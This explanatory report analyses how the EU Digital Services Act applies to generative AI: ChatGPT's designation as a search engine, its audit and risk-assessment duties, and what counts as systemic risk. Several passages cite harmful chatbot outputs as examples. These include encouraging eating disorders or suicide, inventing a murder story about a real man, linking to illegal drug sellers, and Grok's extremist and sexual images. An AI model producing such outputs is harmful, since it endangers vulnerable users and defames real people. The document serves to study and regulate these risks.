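# Auditing generative AI under the EU Digital Services Act: what can be tested, and how

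## What the Digital Services Act requires of the largest services

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, sets duties for companies that carry, store or search for other people's information online. It applies to any such company that offers its service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most of these companies have fairly modest duties, such as providing clear terms and conditions and a way for users to report illegal content. The companies behind a small group of very large services must also study the harm their services could do to society, take steps to reduce that harm, and pay an outside firm every year to check whether they have obeyed the law. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, joined this group on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit,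 Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

### Tiers of duties

The duties come in layers, and a service in a higher layer keeps all the duties of the layers below it. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) draws these layers as a pyramid. The base covers all "intermediary services", including companies that only transmit data, such as internet access providers. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, are one layer up. Online platforms are the layer above that. They are hosting services that also spread the stored information to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. A comment section would probably not make an online newspaper a platform, because the comments are only a side feature of the newspaper.

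The European Union's *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2022), the consolidated German text of the law, separately defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites, and shows the results in any format.

The Act's top tier consists of very large online platforms and very large online search engines, which have at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission (the EU's executive body) must adjust this threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. For a search engine, an active user is someone who submits a query and sees indexed information on the service's interface.

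A service that passes 45 million users takes on the extra duties only after the Commission adopts a decision designating it. The Commission normally relies on the user numbers that the provider reports, but it may use any other information it has, in which case the provider gets ten working days to comment. A company therefore cannot avoid designation by failing to report its size. The user numbers remain uncertain. The trade publication PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) points out that the figures behind the August designations were the companies' own, and that the Commission publishes them without endorsing the counting method.

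The Commission must withdraw a service's designation if the service stays below the threshold for a full year, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in May 2025. The 6 November 2026 version of the European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* contains 28 services. Three are search engines: Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT.

### Risk assessment and mitigation

The top-tier duties begin to apply four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its decision. By then the provider must have finished its first risk assessment under Article 34, in which it analyses its own systemic risks. The Act uses this term for risks such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, fundamental rights or public health. The assessment must cover the design and functioning of the service, including its algorithms, as well as how people use it, deliberate manipulation of it, and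 regional and linguistic differences between member states.

The provider must repeat the risk assessment at least once a year. It must also carry one out before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. This second rule could be the more demanding one for a product that changes every few weeks, but much depends on which impacts count as critical, and the provider initially decides that itself. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the authorities on request.

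Article 35 then requires mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and that fit the risks the provider has found. The law lists eleven kinds of measure from which the provider can choose, including changing the design of the service, testing and adapting algorithms, adding age checks, and marking generated images, audio or video that a person could mistake for the real thing. The provider also has to consider how its measures affect fundamental rights, since a filter that blocks too much can also harm those rights. Article 35 sets no separate deadline. The duty starts on the same day as the others and lasts as long as the designation.

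The company must have a compliance department, separate from its operational teams, that monitors whether it meets these requirements. The department's head reports directly to the company's management body and cannot be removed without that body's prior approval. The management body must also review the company's approach to systemic risk at least once a year.

### The independent audit

Under Article 37, the provider must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The audit covers systemic risk and all the other duties in the DSA's chapter on diligence, from the terms and conditions to the archive of advertisements, as well as any commitments the provider has made under the DSA's voluntary codes of conduct. The provider must give the auditors access to its data and premises and answer their questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation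 (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the "audit regulation" from here on, sets out the detailed rules.

The provider selects the auditor, so the DSA attaches conditions to the choice:

- The auditor may not have sold the provider non-audit services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it.
- The same organisation may not perform these audits for the same provider for more than ten consecutive years.
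- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and a record of objectivity and professional ethics.

The European Commission reads the ban on other services broadly. In its reading, the ban covers consultancy on the relevant software and even a single test of a content moderation system done for the provider's internal purposes. It does not cover ordinary financial auditing, so the big accounting firms can still carry out audits under the Act. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), firms like KPMG, EY and Deloitte do these audits.

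These conditions may not make the auditor independent in any strong sense. They remove side business and success fees, but the main tie remains, because the audited company still picks the auditor, pays the bill and can renew the contract for a decade. Solarova and colleagues call this danger "audit capture" and complain that debate has neglected alternatives such as rotating firms or publicly funded audit bodies. The arrangement gives auditors an incentive to be lenient, but that does not prove that any particular auditor was.

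For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the provider complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the provider's own benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion. "Negative" means it did not comply. Each conclusion requires a "reasonable level of assurance", which the audit regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor who cannot reach that level on some point must explain why in the report.

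The auditor then combines the separate conclusions into one overall opinion on the legal duties, using the same three labels. One negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, so a provider that fails one duty receives the same overall label as a provider that fails them all. To find out how a service did on risks to minors, for example, a reader has to check the conclusion on that duty.

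### Response, publication and the calendar

Any audit opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations and a suggested timetable. Within one month of receiving them, the provider must adopt an audit implementation report that sets out what it will do. Article 37 requires the provider to take "due account" of the recommendations, but it may decline one if it gives its reasons and describes what it has done instead to address the failing. This is less strict than the account given by Sekwenz and colleagues, who describe a negative result as requiring immediate corrective action.

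Finally, under Article 42, the provider must publish the audit report, the results of its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and its audit implementation report within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information, or details that would weaken security or harm users, but it must still send the complete text to the Commission and the national regulator and explain what it removed and why.

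The table applies these rules to ChatGPT's first round. It assumes that OpenAI received its notification on the day of the decision, 31 August 2026, and that everyone takes the full time the law allows.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Latest date for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | Provider | Four months after notification, then at least yearly | End of December 2026 |
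| Mitigation (Article 35) | Provider | None of its own; a continuing duty | In force from end of December 2026 |
| Audit report (Article 37) | Auditor | For a first audit, one year from the start of the audited period | End of December 2027 |
| Audit implementation report (Article 37) | Provider | One month after receiving the recommendations | End of January 2028 |
| Publication (Article 42) | Provider | Three months after receiving the audit report | End of March 2028 |

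The first audited period must be shorter than a year, because the auditor must finish the report within twelve months of that period's first day. The public may have to wait about fifteen months to read the first risk assessment, since the deadline for publishing it depends on the audit report. Regulators receive it sooner, because the provider must send them each document without undue delay once it is complete.

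### Who may examine a service, and the penalties

Four parties may examine a very large service, each for a different purpose. The provider examines its own service to find and reduce its systemic risks. The paid auditor checks the provider's compliance with its duties and gives an opinion. The Commission, together with national authorities, investigates suspected breaches and decides whether the provider has broken the law. Outside researchers, acting in the public interest, study systemic risks and whether the mitigation measures work.

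The European Commission alone enforces the duties that apply only to the largest services. It can demand information, inspect premises, and order a provider to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. It shares enforcement of the other duties with the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the provider has its main EU establishment. OpenAI's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so the law firm Pinsent Masons names the Commission and Ireland's media regulator as the authorities that can make OpenAI disclose data.

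Researchers have more limited access. Under Article 40, a Digital Services Coordinator can approve a researcher for a specific project. This "vetted researcher" can then obtain data that the provider does not publish. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the work. The provider has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, either because it lacks the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers at non-profit groups can also ask for data already public on the service.

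The European Commission describes audits as one of several sources of information that regulators can use, so an audit opinion does not settle whether a provider has broken the law. If the Commission believes a provider has breached the Act, it sends preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 14 days to respond. The Commission may then adopt a decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the preceding year. Supplying misleading information carries a separate fine of up to 1% of turnover. By November 2026, the Commission had listed three DSA fines, against the social network X (€120 million) and the shopping platforms Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million).

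### How a chatbot produces an answer

These rules were written with social networks, marketplaces and conventional search engines in mind. Chatbots work differently, and an auditor needs to understand roughly how.

Suppose a user types: "Which parties are standing in the regional election, and what do they want?" This text is the prompt. Before it reaches the model, the provider's software adds text that the user normally does not see. The most important addition is the "system prompt", which contains the provider's instructions on matters such as the chatbot's tone, the subjects it should treat with care and the tools it may use. The software also adds earlier messages from the conversation and, on some services, notes kept about the user from previous conversations. Two people who type the same question may therefore send the model rather different inputs.

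The model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer adjusted billions of numbers in it, using huge amounts of text, until it became good at predicting how a text continues. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of sample answers, then makes helpful replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Given the combined input, the model calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

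A model's training data doesn't cover later events, so a chatbot asked about a current election will often search the web. In this step, called retrieval, the software sends a query, collects passages from some of the pages it finds and adds them to the model's input so that the answer can draw on them. The answer therefore depends on which pages the search returned at that moment, and the model can still misinterpret a good source or mix it with details it reproduces imperfectly from training.

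Safety filters are usually smaller programs, separate from the model, that check the user's prompt, the draft answer or both. They can block an answer or replace it with a refusal. *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) distinguishes two ways a provider controls its chatbot's output. "Moderating behavior" is mostly done in advance, through the choice of training data and later training. "Moderating content" means adjusting a system already in use, with filters and changed instructions. An auditor who sees only the final answer usually cannot tell which of these controls shaped it.

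Chance also affects the answers, because the software usually draws the next word at random from a list of candidates, with more probable words coming up more often. If one word has a probability of 70% and another 20%, the second will still turn up in about one run out of five, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The same prompt can therefore produce a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next, even if nobody has changed the system. A tester who asks only once has a 98% chance of missing a fault that occurs in one answer out of fifty, although the fault will occur all the time among many millions of users.

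### Why an answer is harder to deal with than a post

The older parts of the DSA are designed for stored content, such as a post that a user uploads and the platform keeps at a particular address. Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content it stores for users, provided that the service does not know about the content or removes it quickly once it does. When a court or authority orders a service to act against illegal content, Article 9 requires the order to identify the item, for example by its exact web address. These rules can work because stored content is still there after someone complains about it, and is gone once the platform deletes it.

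A chatbot generates an answer when somebody asks for it, and usually only that person sees it. The provider may well keep a record of the conversation, and the user can publish a screenshot, which becomes an ordinary post on another service. But deleting the record of a false answer doesn't stop the model from repeating the falsehood, perhaps in other words, to the next person who asks. According to Çetin and colleagues, a platform can take down content that already exists, whereas a provider has to prevent or redirect generated content at the moment of creation.

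This also changes what an auditor can examine. On a social network, an auditor can sample existing posts and count how many break the rules. With a chatbot, the auditor can either read records of real conversations, which only the provider holds and which are full of personal matters, or put questions to the system and judge the answers. Anyone with an account can use the second method, but the results depend heavily on which questions the tester asks and how often. To confirm that a provider has fixed a fault, somebody has to ask again many times, in varied wording, and compare the rate of bad answers before and after, because there is no page whose removal can be checked.

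## Which generative AI services are covered

The DSA has no category for chatbots. Its strictest duties apply to a chatbot only if it fits a category written for other services, and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Lawyers had debated that classification since 2023. Their arguments still affect how much of ChatGPT an auditor must examine and which other AI services could come under the same duties.

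### The case for calling ChatGPT a search engine

To be an online search engine under Article 3(j), a service must be an intermediary that lets people search "in principle, all websites", or all those in one language. The query can be on any subject and can take the form of "a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input". The service then returns results "in any format" in which users can find information related to what they asked for. Anyone who wants to call ChatGPT a search engine therefore has to show four things:

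1. People can enter queries on any subject.
2. ChatGPT can search, in principle, all websites in response.
3. What it returns counts as results.
4. It is an intermediary service.

ChatGPT clearly allows queries, since users can type a phrase or make a voice request on any subject. Many prompts aren't queries, such as requests to write a birthday speech or repair a spreadsheet formula, but the definition only requires that the service allow queries.

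The requirement to search websites is harder to meet, since a model on its own only continues text. But ChatGPT has had a web search feature since October 2024. One could object that this feature relies on outside search companies and content partners, and that some publishers block it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) answers that the law only requires a search of all websites "in principle". Google indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and publishers can keep their pages out of Google by the same technical means. The paper also cites a 2025 figure that ChatGPT used search for 46% of queries, which suggests that search is more than a minor feature.

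It is less obvious that a generated answer is a search result. A conventional result leads to a page somebody else wrote, whereas ChatGPT writes a new text, which may blend several pages and add a claim that none of them contains. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that generated answers still qualify, because Article 3(j) allows results in any format and never mentions links. Recital 119 of the AI Act, a separate EU law from 2024, supports this reading. It describes a chatbot that searches the web, combines the results with its existing knowledge and generates "a single output that combines different sources of information", and it treats such a chatbot as one way of providing an online search engine. Google and Bing also remain search engines even though they now place generated summaries among their results.

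This reply works well when ChatGPT summarises pages it has just retrieved, but much less well when it answers from training alone, because then there are no search results to present in any format.

### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The critics' strongest argument concerns the requirement that a search engine be an intermediary service. An intermediary carries or stores information that comes from someone else. The DSA recognises three kinds: mere conduits, which only transmit information; caching services, which keep temporary copies to speed up transmission; and hosting services, which store it. Intermediaries have limited liability for this content because they do not control it the way an editor does.

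Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), argue that generative AI doesn't match this pattern because the user supplies only the prompt and the system generates the output. The company behind the system therefore resembles a content provider such as a publisher. In a 2011 case involving eBay, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host can lose its protection if it stops being neutral, for instance by promoting its users' offers. In a 2023 paper that Lorente and Gardhouse discuss, Hacker and colleagues reason that generating the text interferes with content far more than promoting it does.

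One answer is that ordinary search engines also fit the three kinds badly. Google doesn't store web pages because its users asked it to, yet the Act calls search engines intermediaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the consultancy AWO, made this point in an early post on a London School of Economics blog. It shows that a poor fit doesn't exclude a service, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about neutrality, since Google's links still lead to other people's pages.

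Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service. Users expect to return to old conversations, so they implicitly ask OpenAI to store their prompts. Paying users can also build "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and publish them for others. This part of ChatGPT looks a lot like a platform, although the law has an exception for minor ancillary features, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use custom GPTs. However, most of the worrying content is in ChatGPT's answers, which Lorente and Gardhouse concede don't meet the definition of hosted information.

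Schaal and his co-authors would instead classify a service by what it does for people. They point out that the Commission already took a "functional approach" when it fined X in December 2025, using substance rather than formal labels to decide who the "provider" was. On this reading, if people use ChatGPT to find information on the web, it should have a search engine's duties, whatever technology produces the answer. Bassini and Palumbo have doubts but come close to this position for practical reasons. They would accept an imperfect fit in which a chatbot's provider takes on the DSA's risk duties and in return gets the DSA's lighter liability for illegal content.

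The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* suggests that calling ChatGPT a platform would have benefited OpenAI, because it would have implied that the model's output is third-party material that OpenAI merely hosts. Calling it a search engine avoids saying this outright, but leaves open who is liable when ChatGPT states something false and defamatory about a real person.

The functional reading seems reasonable for answers that draw on a web search. It follows the wording on formats and matches how people use the product. But no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Schaal and his co-authors wrote in February 2026. Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their designations in the EU courts, according to Pinsent Masons. If OpenAI did the same, its most promising ground would probably be whether its service counts as an intermediary.

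### The designation of 31 August 2026

The Commission took most of a year to decide. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over six months, well above the threshold. In April 2026 the Commission was still analysing the question, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that large language models could fall under the DSA on a "case-by-case basis", according to Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026).

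On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. By then OpenAI's figure had risen to an average of 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, above Bing's 119 million and well below Google Search's 364 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

The European Commission has published only very brief reasoning. It describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission doesn't say what ChatGPT is a hybrid of. Lorente and Gardhouse, who used the word before the designation, meant a mixture of search engine and platform. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, adds a third element,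 something close to a publisher of its own content. The full decision might explain the term, but on 6 November 2026 the Commission still listed the decision as "not yet available".

The top-tier duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

All of OpenAI's figures count users of "ChatGPT search", its online search features, rather than users of ChatGPT as a whole. Lorente and Gardhouse would count all ChatGPT users, because the software can start a search during any conversation, even if the user didn't choose to. The choice of count made no difference to the designation, since search users alone were more than three times the threshold, but it would matter a great deal for a smaller chatbot.

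### Conversations without a web search

It is unclear whether the DSA's strictest duties apply when a user talks to ChatGPT about, for example, a divorce, and the software never searches the web.

The designation names "ChatGPT", without limiting it to search. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Bassini notes that the user count, by contrast, covered only the search feature. He concludes that the Commission could still apply the Act either to the search functions or to the whole service. Politico reporters, as relayed by The Next Web, took the narrower view. In their example, a request for the names of the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. This would be an odd distinction, since misinformation in the conversation could influence a voter just as much.

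Earlier designations give some support to the narrow view. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp because of the 51.7 million users of its Channels feature. So a decision that names a whole app doesn't necessarily cover everything in it. However, Snapchat is only partly comparable to a chatbot. The DSA's platform duties don't cover Snapchat's private messages because they count as communication between people, whereas a chatbot conversation involves only one person.

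One argument for covering the conversation is that the model itself works like a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research suggesting that models store facts in a form comparable to an index, and they warn against excluding a service because of its technical design. The DSA's wording gives this argument little support. Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and a model working from its training data doesn't search any. Recital 119 of the AI Act also weighs against this argument, because it treats a chatbot as a search engine "to the extent that" it performs searches.

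The idea of a "related system" is more promising. Under Article 34, the risk assessment must cover the systems related to a service as well as the service itself, though the Act doesn't define the term. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating ChatGPT's chat function as a related system, and the product's design supports it. Search and chat share one window, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* confirms that the software can start a search depending on what the user asks. A single conversation may therefore move in and out of search without the user choosing to search. If the chat function is a related system, OpenAI must assess the risks of the conversation about the divorce, and the auditor must check that it did.

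If sharing a model or a window is enough to make a system "related", the term might cover nearly everything OpenAI sells, even though the Commission counted only search users. A court might prefer a narrower meaning, such as the systems that help the search function work. PPC Land also notes that ChatGPT has no fixed boundary between the assistant, its web search, its memory of users and its advertising.

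Even if the broad reading prevailed, not every duty would apply. In their earlier post, Vermeulen and Lemoine took the view that a related system is subject only to risk assessment and mitigation, while the designated service also has duties such as keeping a public archive of advertisements. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, so whether an advertisement beside an ordinary conversation has to go into that archive could depend on whether the conversation counts as part of the designated service or of a related system.

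If the argument fails, an auditor still has reason to examine the model. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the quality of ChatGPT's search answers also depends on the model's training data and design, and on how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. But the audit would not cover harm that arises only in conversation, such as emotional dependence.

In its announcement, the Commission claims the power to examine "any related system" where applicable, and names minors and mental well-being among the risks. But the same sentences apply to Reddit and Roblox, so we can infer little from them about ChatGPT in particular. The Commission's first formal request for information to OpenAI may be more revealing, but the Commission's register showed none by early November.

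### Programming interfaces, smaller chatbots and built-in answers

Companies can also use OpenAI's models through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send text to a model and receive text back. OpenAI's DSA transparency report for 2025 covers ChatGPT Search, ChatGPT, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora, but doesn't list the API. This omission seems right under Article 3(j), at least for a model without a search tool, because the model doesn't search websites and the public doesn't enter queries into it directly. A customer who builds a web-searching chatbot on top of the model may well be providing a search engine, and would then need its own user count.

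In October 2025 the Commission indicated that the DSA could still cover large AI models if a company integrated them into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. For example, if a designated marketplace rents a model for its shopping assistant, the marketplace has to assess the risks, and the model's developer doesn't acquire top-tier duties by renting it out.

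A standalone chatbot that searches the web but has fewer than 45 million users in the EU probably counts as an online search engine of ordinary size. It must meet the general duties, such as naming a contact point for authorities and publishing its user numbers every six months, but it does not have to assess systemic risks or undergo a yearly audit. ChatGPT was in this position before August 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated it as subject to the general search engine duties since 2024.

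Whether a chatbot reaches the threshold can depend on which users are counted. Imagine a chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 30 million see web results. It is below the threshold if only search users count, as in OpenAI's own figures, but above it if all users count, as Lorente and Gardhouse propose. A chatbot without web search might stay out of the top tier at any size. It doesn't search websites, and it usually isn't a platform either, because it doesn't spread its users' information to the public.

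The law firm Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants with web search to read the decision closely. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the firm advises services with a large European audience to start their risk assessments before any designation, since four months is a short time to produce one.

AI answers inside Google Search or Bing need no new designation, because the Commission designated both search engines in April 2023. But it is still unclear how many of the search engines' duties apply to the AI part. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing, could be either an integral part of Bing, with all of Bing's duties, or a related system, with only the duties of risk assessment and mitigation. AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates on its results page, seem to fit the first option better, since they answer the same query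 on the same page as the links. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its data access rights under the DSA to study whether these summaries draw readers away from news sites.

Google's Gemini chatbot, by contrast, isn't on the Commission's list of designated services. Google therefore has quite different duties for two products that can give a user much the same answer.

A chatbot built into a designated service isn't always covered by the Act's platform duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine concluded in their earlier post that those duties would not cover Snapchat's My AI, which was then available only inside the messaging part of the app. Grok, by contrast, is part of the social network X, and the Commission is investigating it there.

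### The AI Act and the gap between the two laws

OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The term "systemic risk" has rather different meanings in the two laws. The AI Act's duties apply to a model before anyone builds it into a product, whereas the DSA's apply to a service that the public uses.

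The AI Act addresses its overlap with the DSA in a recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. According to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 118*, a model embedded in a designated service comes under the DSA's risk management rules. The corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover.

OpenAI might therefore argue that a proper DSA risk assessment for ChatGPT also satisfies part of the AI Act. The relief would probably be small, because the presumption covers only AI Act duties that have a counterpart in the DSA, and a danger such as help with building biological weapons may well count as a risk outside the DSA. The presumption also would not obviously apply to models offered through OpenAI's API, which can be used without a designated service.

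Duties on the model can't replace duties on the application, as Bassini and Palumbo explain with the example of a chatbot that might encourage a user to harm himself. The model's developer can test how the model responds to prompts about suicide and train it to respond more safely. But some safeguards belong in the application, such as showing a warning, interrupting the conversation or contacting the emergency services. The AI Act's systemic risk rules for models don't cover these safeguards, but Bassini and Palumbo think the DSA could.

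Whether it does so for ChatGPT depends on the unresolved scope of the designation. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, told Politico that ChatGPT is "much more than a search engine". In her view, risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative design, fall outside the DSA's strongest duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thinks the AI Act's guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights. If both are right, neither set of systemic risk duties covers a teenager's dependence on ChatGPT. Bassini is more optimistic and expects the Commission to be able to require protective measures inside the application, including emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk.

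The gap is wider for other products, such as companion chatbots that never search the web. One of these could have tens of millions of European users without its provider having to carry out a systemic risk assessment under the DSA. The developer may have duties under the AI Act if the underlying model is capable enough, but those duties concern the model, and a company that pays to use another company's model may not have them.

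## Which model outputs count as a systemic risk

Most bad answers from a chatbot, even one with more than a hundred million users, fall outside the DSA. Examples include miscounting the letters in a word or getting the year of a film wrong. The provider only has to assess risks that belong to one of the four groups in Article 34(1) and are "systemic", a word the Act does not define.

### The four groups of risk

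The table gives invented examples of chatbot answers that would and would not fall under each group of risks in the DSA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), with one example of each kind per group. The examples are based only on the law's wording, because no DSA fine so far has concerned a chatbot's answers.

| Risk group | Answers that would fall under it | Answers that would not |
|---|---|---|
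| Illegal content | Users ask where to get sleeping pills without a prescription, and the chatbot regularly links to shops that sell them illegally | A film review full of swear words, which breaks the provider's own rules but no law |
| Fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and consumer protection | Users ask about private individuals, and the chatbot invents criminal records for some of them | The wrong publication year for a novel |
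| Civic discourse, elections and public security | In the week before an election, the chatbot tells voters in one region that polling stations close two hours later than they do | An accurate summary of a party's tax plan that costs the party votes |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | In long conversations, the chatbot encourages users with eating disorders to eat less | Correct and tactful information about a serious illness that upsets the user |

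Whether an answer creates a risk does not depend on its accuracy alone, since the working links to illegal pharmacies create one and the false content of the novel does not.

EU law and the laws of each member state determine which content is illegal. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found Nazi symbols and propaganda for ISIS among images made by the chatbot Grok. France and Germany strictly regulate the distribution of such material, while other countries may allow some of it. A provider therefore can't assess the risk of illegal content with a single EU-wide list of forbidden topics.

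It is less clear whether a chatbot "disseminates" illegal content under the Act when it shows a text to one person in private. The Act's recitals describe this risk mainly in terms of rapid and wide spread, for example through accounts with a very large audience. A provider could argue that a private answer doesn't spread. That argument is weaker if the system writes much the same illegal text for ten thousand people separately, because the text then has as many readers as a popular post. It is weaker still for links to illegal pages, since leading people to pages is what a search engine does.

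The other three groups don't depend on dissemination. They cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on the interests they list, so a provider can't wait until someone is harmed before it looks into a risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it made up a story that he had murdered his children. A single case like this is mainly a matter for data protection or defamation law, but it falls under Article 34 if the system regularly makes up such stories about private individuals.

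Non-discrimination also belongs to the fundamental rights group, and auditors can measure it by comparing how a chatbot treats different people.

The groups overlap. In *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, Yaşar (2026) places the sexual images that Grok made of real people under several of them, including illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors.

### What makes a risk systemic

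Even specialists find it hard to say what counts as a systemic risk. AlgorithmWatch researchers gathered more than thirty real cases of potential systemic risk for *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) and picked out seven as "grey areas".

Article 34 requires providers to consider the severity and probability of each risk. A recital adds that they could consider how many people the harm may affect, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. For example, the harm from a wrong dose of a heart medicine may be harder to undo than the harm from a wrong museum opening time.

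A rare fault can affect many people when a service has many users. Suppose each of ChatGPT's 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU asked one health question a month, and one answer in 10,000 recommended a dangerous dose. The risk to each user would be very low, but about 18,600 people would receive a dangerous answer every month.

Large numbers alone don't make a risk systemic, since a million wrong film release dates do little harm. It is harder to classify harm that is rare but severe, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide in a handful of conversations a year. The DSA's fourth group of systemic risks covers "serious negative consequences" to a person's physical and mental well-being, which suggests that grave harm to a few people can be enough. A sensible test is whether another user in a similar state would probably get a similar answer. If so, the harm comes from the way the system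 works, and the first conversation is evidence of a wider problem.

Averages can hide the regional and linguistic differences that the assessment must cover. If a chatbot gets 20% of election questions wrong in Latvian but only 1% wrong in other languages, and one question in a hundred is in Latvian, its overall error rate is only about 1.2%. A provider that tests mainly in English would miss the high error rate in Latvian.

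### What a diligent assessment would contain

Article 34 requires providers to assess their risks "diligently" but prescribes no method. The Commission's enforcement has begun to clarify what that means. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of specific evidence about its own service, such as tests. Sarah K (2026) reports in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* that the Commission also called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had given too little weight to outside evidence.

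By the same standard, a chatbot provider couldn't just write that language models sometimes make mistakes and that it takes accuracy seriously. Nobody has published an official template for chatbots, but the Act and these cases suggest that a diligent assessment would contain at least the following:

- **The functions it covers.** The provider lists everything users can do with the service, such as search, open conversation, image editing and stored memories, and gives reasons for leaving anything out.
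- **Evidence of real use.** Records and complaints show how often people ask about medicines, elections or self-harm, and what goes wrong.
- **Tests of the finished product.** Testers question the service with its system prompt, search tool and filters in place, because a test of the bare model could give quite different results.
- **The effects of design.** The provider examines whether features such as a flattering tone, long memory or the choice of web sources make harm more likely.
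- **Deliberate misuse.** People may try to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules, or publish web pages meant to mislead its search tool.
- **Outside knowledge.** The recitals tell providers to use the best available scientific insights and to test their assumptions with the groups most affected.
- **Ratings with reasons.** For each risk, the provider explains how severe and how probable it is, in which countries and languages, and how much risk remains after mitigation.

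The regulators' publications are an obvious source of outside knowledge. The first official report on recurrent systemic risks already covered generative AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, gives particular attention to the protection of minors in its *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026).

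Suppose a provider's records show that two million people in the EU ask the chatbot how or when to vote in the month before an election, and testers put several thousand such questions to the live product. They find errors in 3% of the answers, and 0.5% of the answers contain an error that could prevent someone from voting, such as a wrong registration deadline. If each person asks once, that 0.5% corresponds to roughly 10,000 answers.

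The provider then finds that most of these errors concern one region, where the search tool keeps retrieving a page about the previous election. The probability of harm to any single user is low, but voters cannot recover lost votes after polling day, and the errors could affect a close result in that region. A diligent provider would treat this as a serious risk, correct the retrieval and repeat the test. An assessment that reported only "97% accuracy on election questions" would have hidden the concentration of errors in one region.

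Severity and probability need separate attention, since a provider can get either wrong. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess either one for scam advertisements, some of which use AI-generated imitations of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

### The assessment before a launch

Providers must also assess some features before launching them, but the Act doesn't say which impacts are "critical" enough to trigger this duty. In 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a programme that paid users to watch videos. TikTok had launched the programme without assessing it first, and withdrew it in the EU after the proceedings began.

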